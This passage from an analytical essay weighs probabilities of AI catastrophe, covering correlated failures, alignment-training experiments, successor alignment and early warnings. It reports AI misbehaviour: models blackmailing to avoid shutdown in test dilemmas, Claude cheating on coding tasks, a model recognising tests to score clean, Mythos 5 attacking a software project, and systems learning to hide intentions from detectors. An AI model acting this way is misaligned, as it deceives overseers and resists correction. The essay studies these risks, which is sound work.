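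Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy, which Yudkowsky himself named. Suppose each of the 24 things has a 95% chance of going right. If they are independent, the chance that they all go right is 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or about 29%. For the overall chance to be 90%, each would need about 99.6%. Few people would assign 99.6% to something nobody has tried, so a pessimist can make survival look as unlikely as he wants by adding to the list. Yudkowsky objected when Silver reasoned this way about Trump's chances and when Kaufman did so about cryonics, and his objection applies equally to humanity's survival.

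Without some idea of how the 24 things are related, we can conclude very little from the 95% figures about the chance that all of them succeed. Adams's rule gives no minimum above zero for that chance. The maximum is 95%, which would be right if the same cause made them all succeed or all fail.

Simplicia gives the example of programs that turn text into pictures. Someone could once have argued that such a program must learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go well together, and that nobody could get all of this right at once. Yet the programs exist, because the problems were not independent. A reader of the dialogue pointed out that nobody did get it all right at once. The first programs made crazy pictures, and developers could improve them over many versions because a bad picture does little harm. The example is good evidence against multiplying the 24 probabilities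 as if they were unrelated, but it gives no reason to think developers can manage without retries.

Doomimir only answers that the question is stupid, and Simplicia turns to ask the audience. A pessimist's best answer is that the conditions really are separate, because the change is so large. A system that becomes able to overpower people gains options it never had in training. It may also think in new ways, or build successors that work differently inside. A method that handles the new options might still fail on the successors. Space probes have the same problem. A better antenna would not have saved the Mars Observer, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked past a valve for eleven months.

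But a large change would also be a common cause of many failures. *AGI Ruin* itself predicts that one sharp gain in capability could break many safeguards at about the same time. Suppose a reader thinks the change is equally likely to be large or small. If it is large, each of the 24 things has a 90% chance of going right, and if it is small, each has a 99.8% chance, independently in both cases. Each one still has about a 95% chance overall, but the chance that all 24 go right is 8% if the change is large and 95% if it is small. That averages about 52%, compared with 29% if the 24 were fully independent.

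Most of the disagreement is then about how large the change will be, and listing 24 of its consequences doesn't make a large one more likely. A pessimist with strong reasons to expect a large change can fairly defend the 8%, but he also has to show that every item on the list is necessary for survival. If humanity would survive half of the futures in which something goes wrong, its overall chance would be 54% even with a large change.

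Correlation between failures makes success more likely when everything has to go right, but less likely when any one method would be enough. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, discusses methods that monitor AI systems or train them not to seek control. Even people who like these methods typically expect them to break down at some point, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. According to the essay, this breakdown is highly correlated across methods. Christiano points out that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, just as fears can. Five independent methods with a 30% chance each would give an 83% chance that at least one works, but if they all break down at the same point, the chance is only 30%.

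### Training that carries over

Experiments can show how far alignment training carries over between situations people can observe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave better on a test of fictional ethical dilemmas, like those in which models had used blackmail to avoid being switched off.

Training a model on cases similar to those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

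In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training generalized poorly. How well training generalizes seems to depend a lot on what developers train a model on.

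Both findings are about models that had no real chance of taking over the world, so a pessimist could have predicted the good results as well as the bad ones. Suppose that alignment that would survive the change to much stronger systems has a 90% chance of carrying over between ordinary situations, and alignment that wouldn't survive has a 60% chance. A reader who thought it 50% likely to survive should move to 60% after seeing it carry over (a likelihood ratio of 1.5) and to 20% after seeing it fail to carry over (a ratio of one quarter). The failure is more informative because methods that don't work across a small change are unlikely to work across a large one.

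Lindsey's remark is therefore a serious warning about developers' current methods. It is much weaker evidence about the methods they will have by the first critical try, because they can replace the ones they have seen fail. Kutasov and colleagues did something like this when they found that advice and stories worked where training on the test cases did not. But no experiment on a single generation of models can show whether developers can keep improving their methods quickly enough.

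### AI systems that align their successors

One proposal is to have AI systems do much of this work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a review of the book, describes two ways this could succeed. In the first, developers create systems that are about as capable as people and trustworthy enough to hold any amount of power, then ask them to align the next generation. In the second, developers need only a system that follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert a year. That system trains a successor that can be trusted with two-year tasks, the successor trains a more capable one, and so on, so that no system has to align one vastly more capable than itself.

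The reviewer presents this as a plausible story, but it requires every handover to succeed. If there are ten handovers, and each has a 95% chance of preserving alignment given that the earlier ones did, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because a method that has worked nine times will probably work a tenth, or lower, because an unnoticed fault in the first generation could pass to all the others.

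Commenters objected that the first route assumes alignment is already solved, since developers would need a system they can trust completely. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. People can check a program automatically, but it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI system has made it more trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares think any system able to solve alignment would be too capable to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder people.

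The reviewer concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a probability of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%. A commenter compared this to not knowing the last digit of 139!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139. Someone might think every digit is equally likely until they notice that one of the numbers multiplied is 10, so the last digit must be 0. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had found reasoning of this kind about AI, though less clear and concise. If so, critics should be able to check it step by step, as they can with the factorial. The first three steps of the argument come fairly close to that standard, but the last two depend on how training will affect systems that nobody has built.

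### If people get more than one try

Even if the first critical try is less final than Yudkowsky thinks, because a misaligned system bungles its attempt to take control or gains power slowly enough for people to react, correcting the mistake could do great harm. The researcher who expected humanity to have many chances also expects AI models to become deeply integrated into infrastructure, and accepts that they could cause extinction if they all turned malicious at once. A less extreme fault in systems that run hospitals and power grids might be fixable only by switching them off, which would seriously harm the people who depend on them.

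Correction could also come too late. A company that stops to fix a fault can lose its lead to one that doesn't, so Yudkowsky's point about rival developers applies even if failure isn't fatal. Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. A reader could therefore reject the last two steps of Yudkowsky's argument and still expect people to respond badly.

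Still, she should be less worried than before. A commenter in the discussion of *The Problem* thought a takeover would be about three times less likely if people spent three years working with nearly human-level systems before superintelligent ones arrived. Someone who put the risk at 60% would then lower it to 20%. The factor of three is one person's guess, but more time to find and fix faults should reduce the risk somewhat.

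People might also be able to postpone the first critical try. A system that could overpower everyone today might be unable to do so after the security improvements that Kraus describes. The threshold for a critical try would then rise along with AI's abilities. This would help only while the defences kept up, and they might depend on AI systems that people can't fully trust.

### Warnings that people notice and act on

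Optimists often rely on a chain of steps too, in which AI systems show early warning signs, people notice them, and people act on them in time. If each step has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance that all three happen is about 51%.

Some kinds of warning have already appeared, including Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project. A scheming AI might give no warning while it waited for a better opportunity. But a commenter on the *non-review* noted that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected stronger AI systems to spoil its chances later.

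Noticing a warning can take more than reading test scores. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but the model had realised when it was being tested. Anthropic's interpretability researchers studied this awareness, so people did catch the problem, but someone who saw only the score would have taken it as good news.

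Warnings can also be very small. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Newton's theory of motion, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. One of the few hints was that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from the theory's predictions. A regulator would have been right to reject a near-light-speed mission because of Mercury's orbit, but few people would have had the nerve.

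Christiano is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about the science but has serious doubts about whether people would act. He expects no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems pose a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year, and thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even then. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and he lowered that estimate because of covid-19.

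People can also make the next warning harder to see. *AGI Ruin* points out that if developers train a system whenever a detector finds bad intentions in its thinking, they teach it partly to have better intentions and partly to have bad ones that the detector misses. Fewer alarms would then be poor evidence that the system's intentions had improved.

An optimist might reply that there will be many warnings and people need to heed only one, but this reply is weaker if people would ignore each warning for the same reason. If each of ten warnings has an independent 20% chance of leading people to fix the problem, the chance that at least one does is 89%. But a company that ignores the first warning because heeding it would let a rival overtake it will probably ignore the second too. If the warnings all succeed or fail together, the chance is still 20%.

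Humanity might not need warnings if ordinary training gives AI systems good enough goals. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of that, and a 51% chance that the chain of warnings works if training fails. Humanity's chance of avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI is then about 76%. But she has to estimate the 51% for futures in which ordinary training has failed. If it failed because companies were in a hurry, they are less likely to stop for a warning, and the 51% should be lower.
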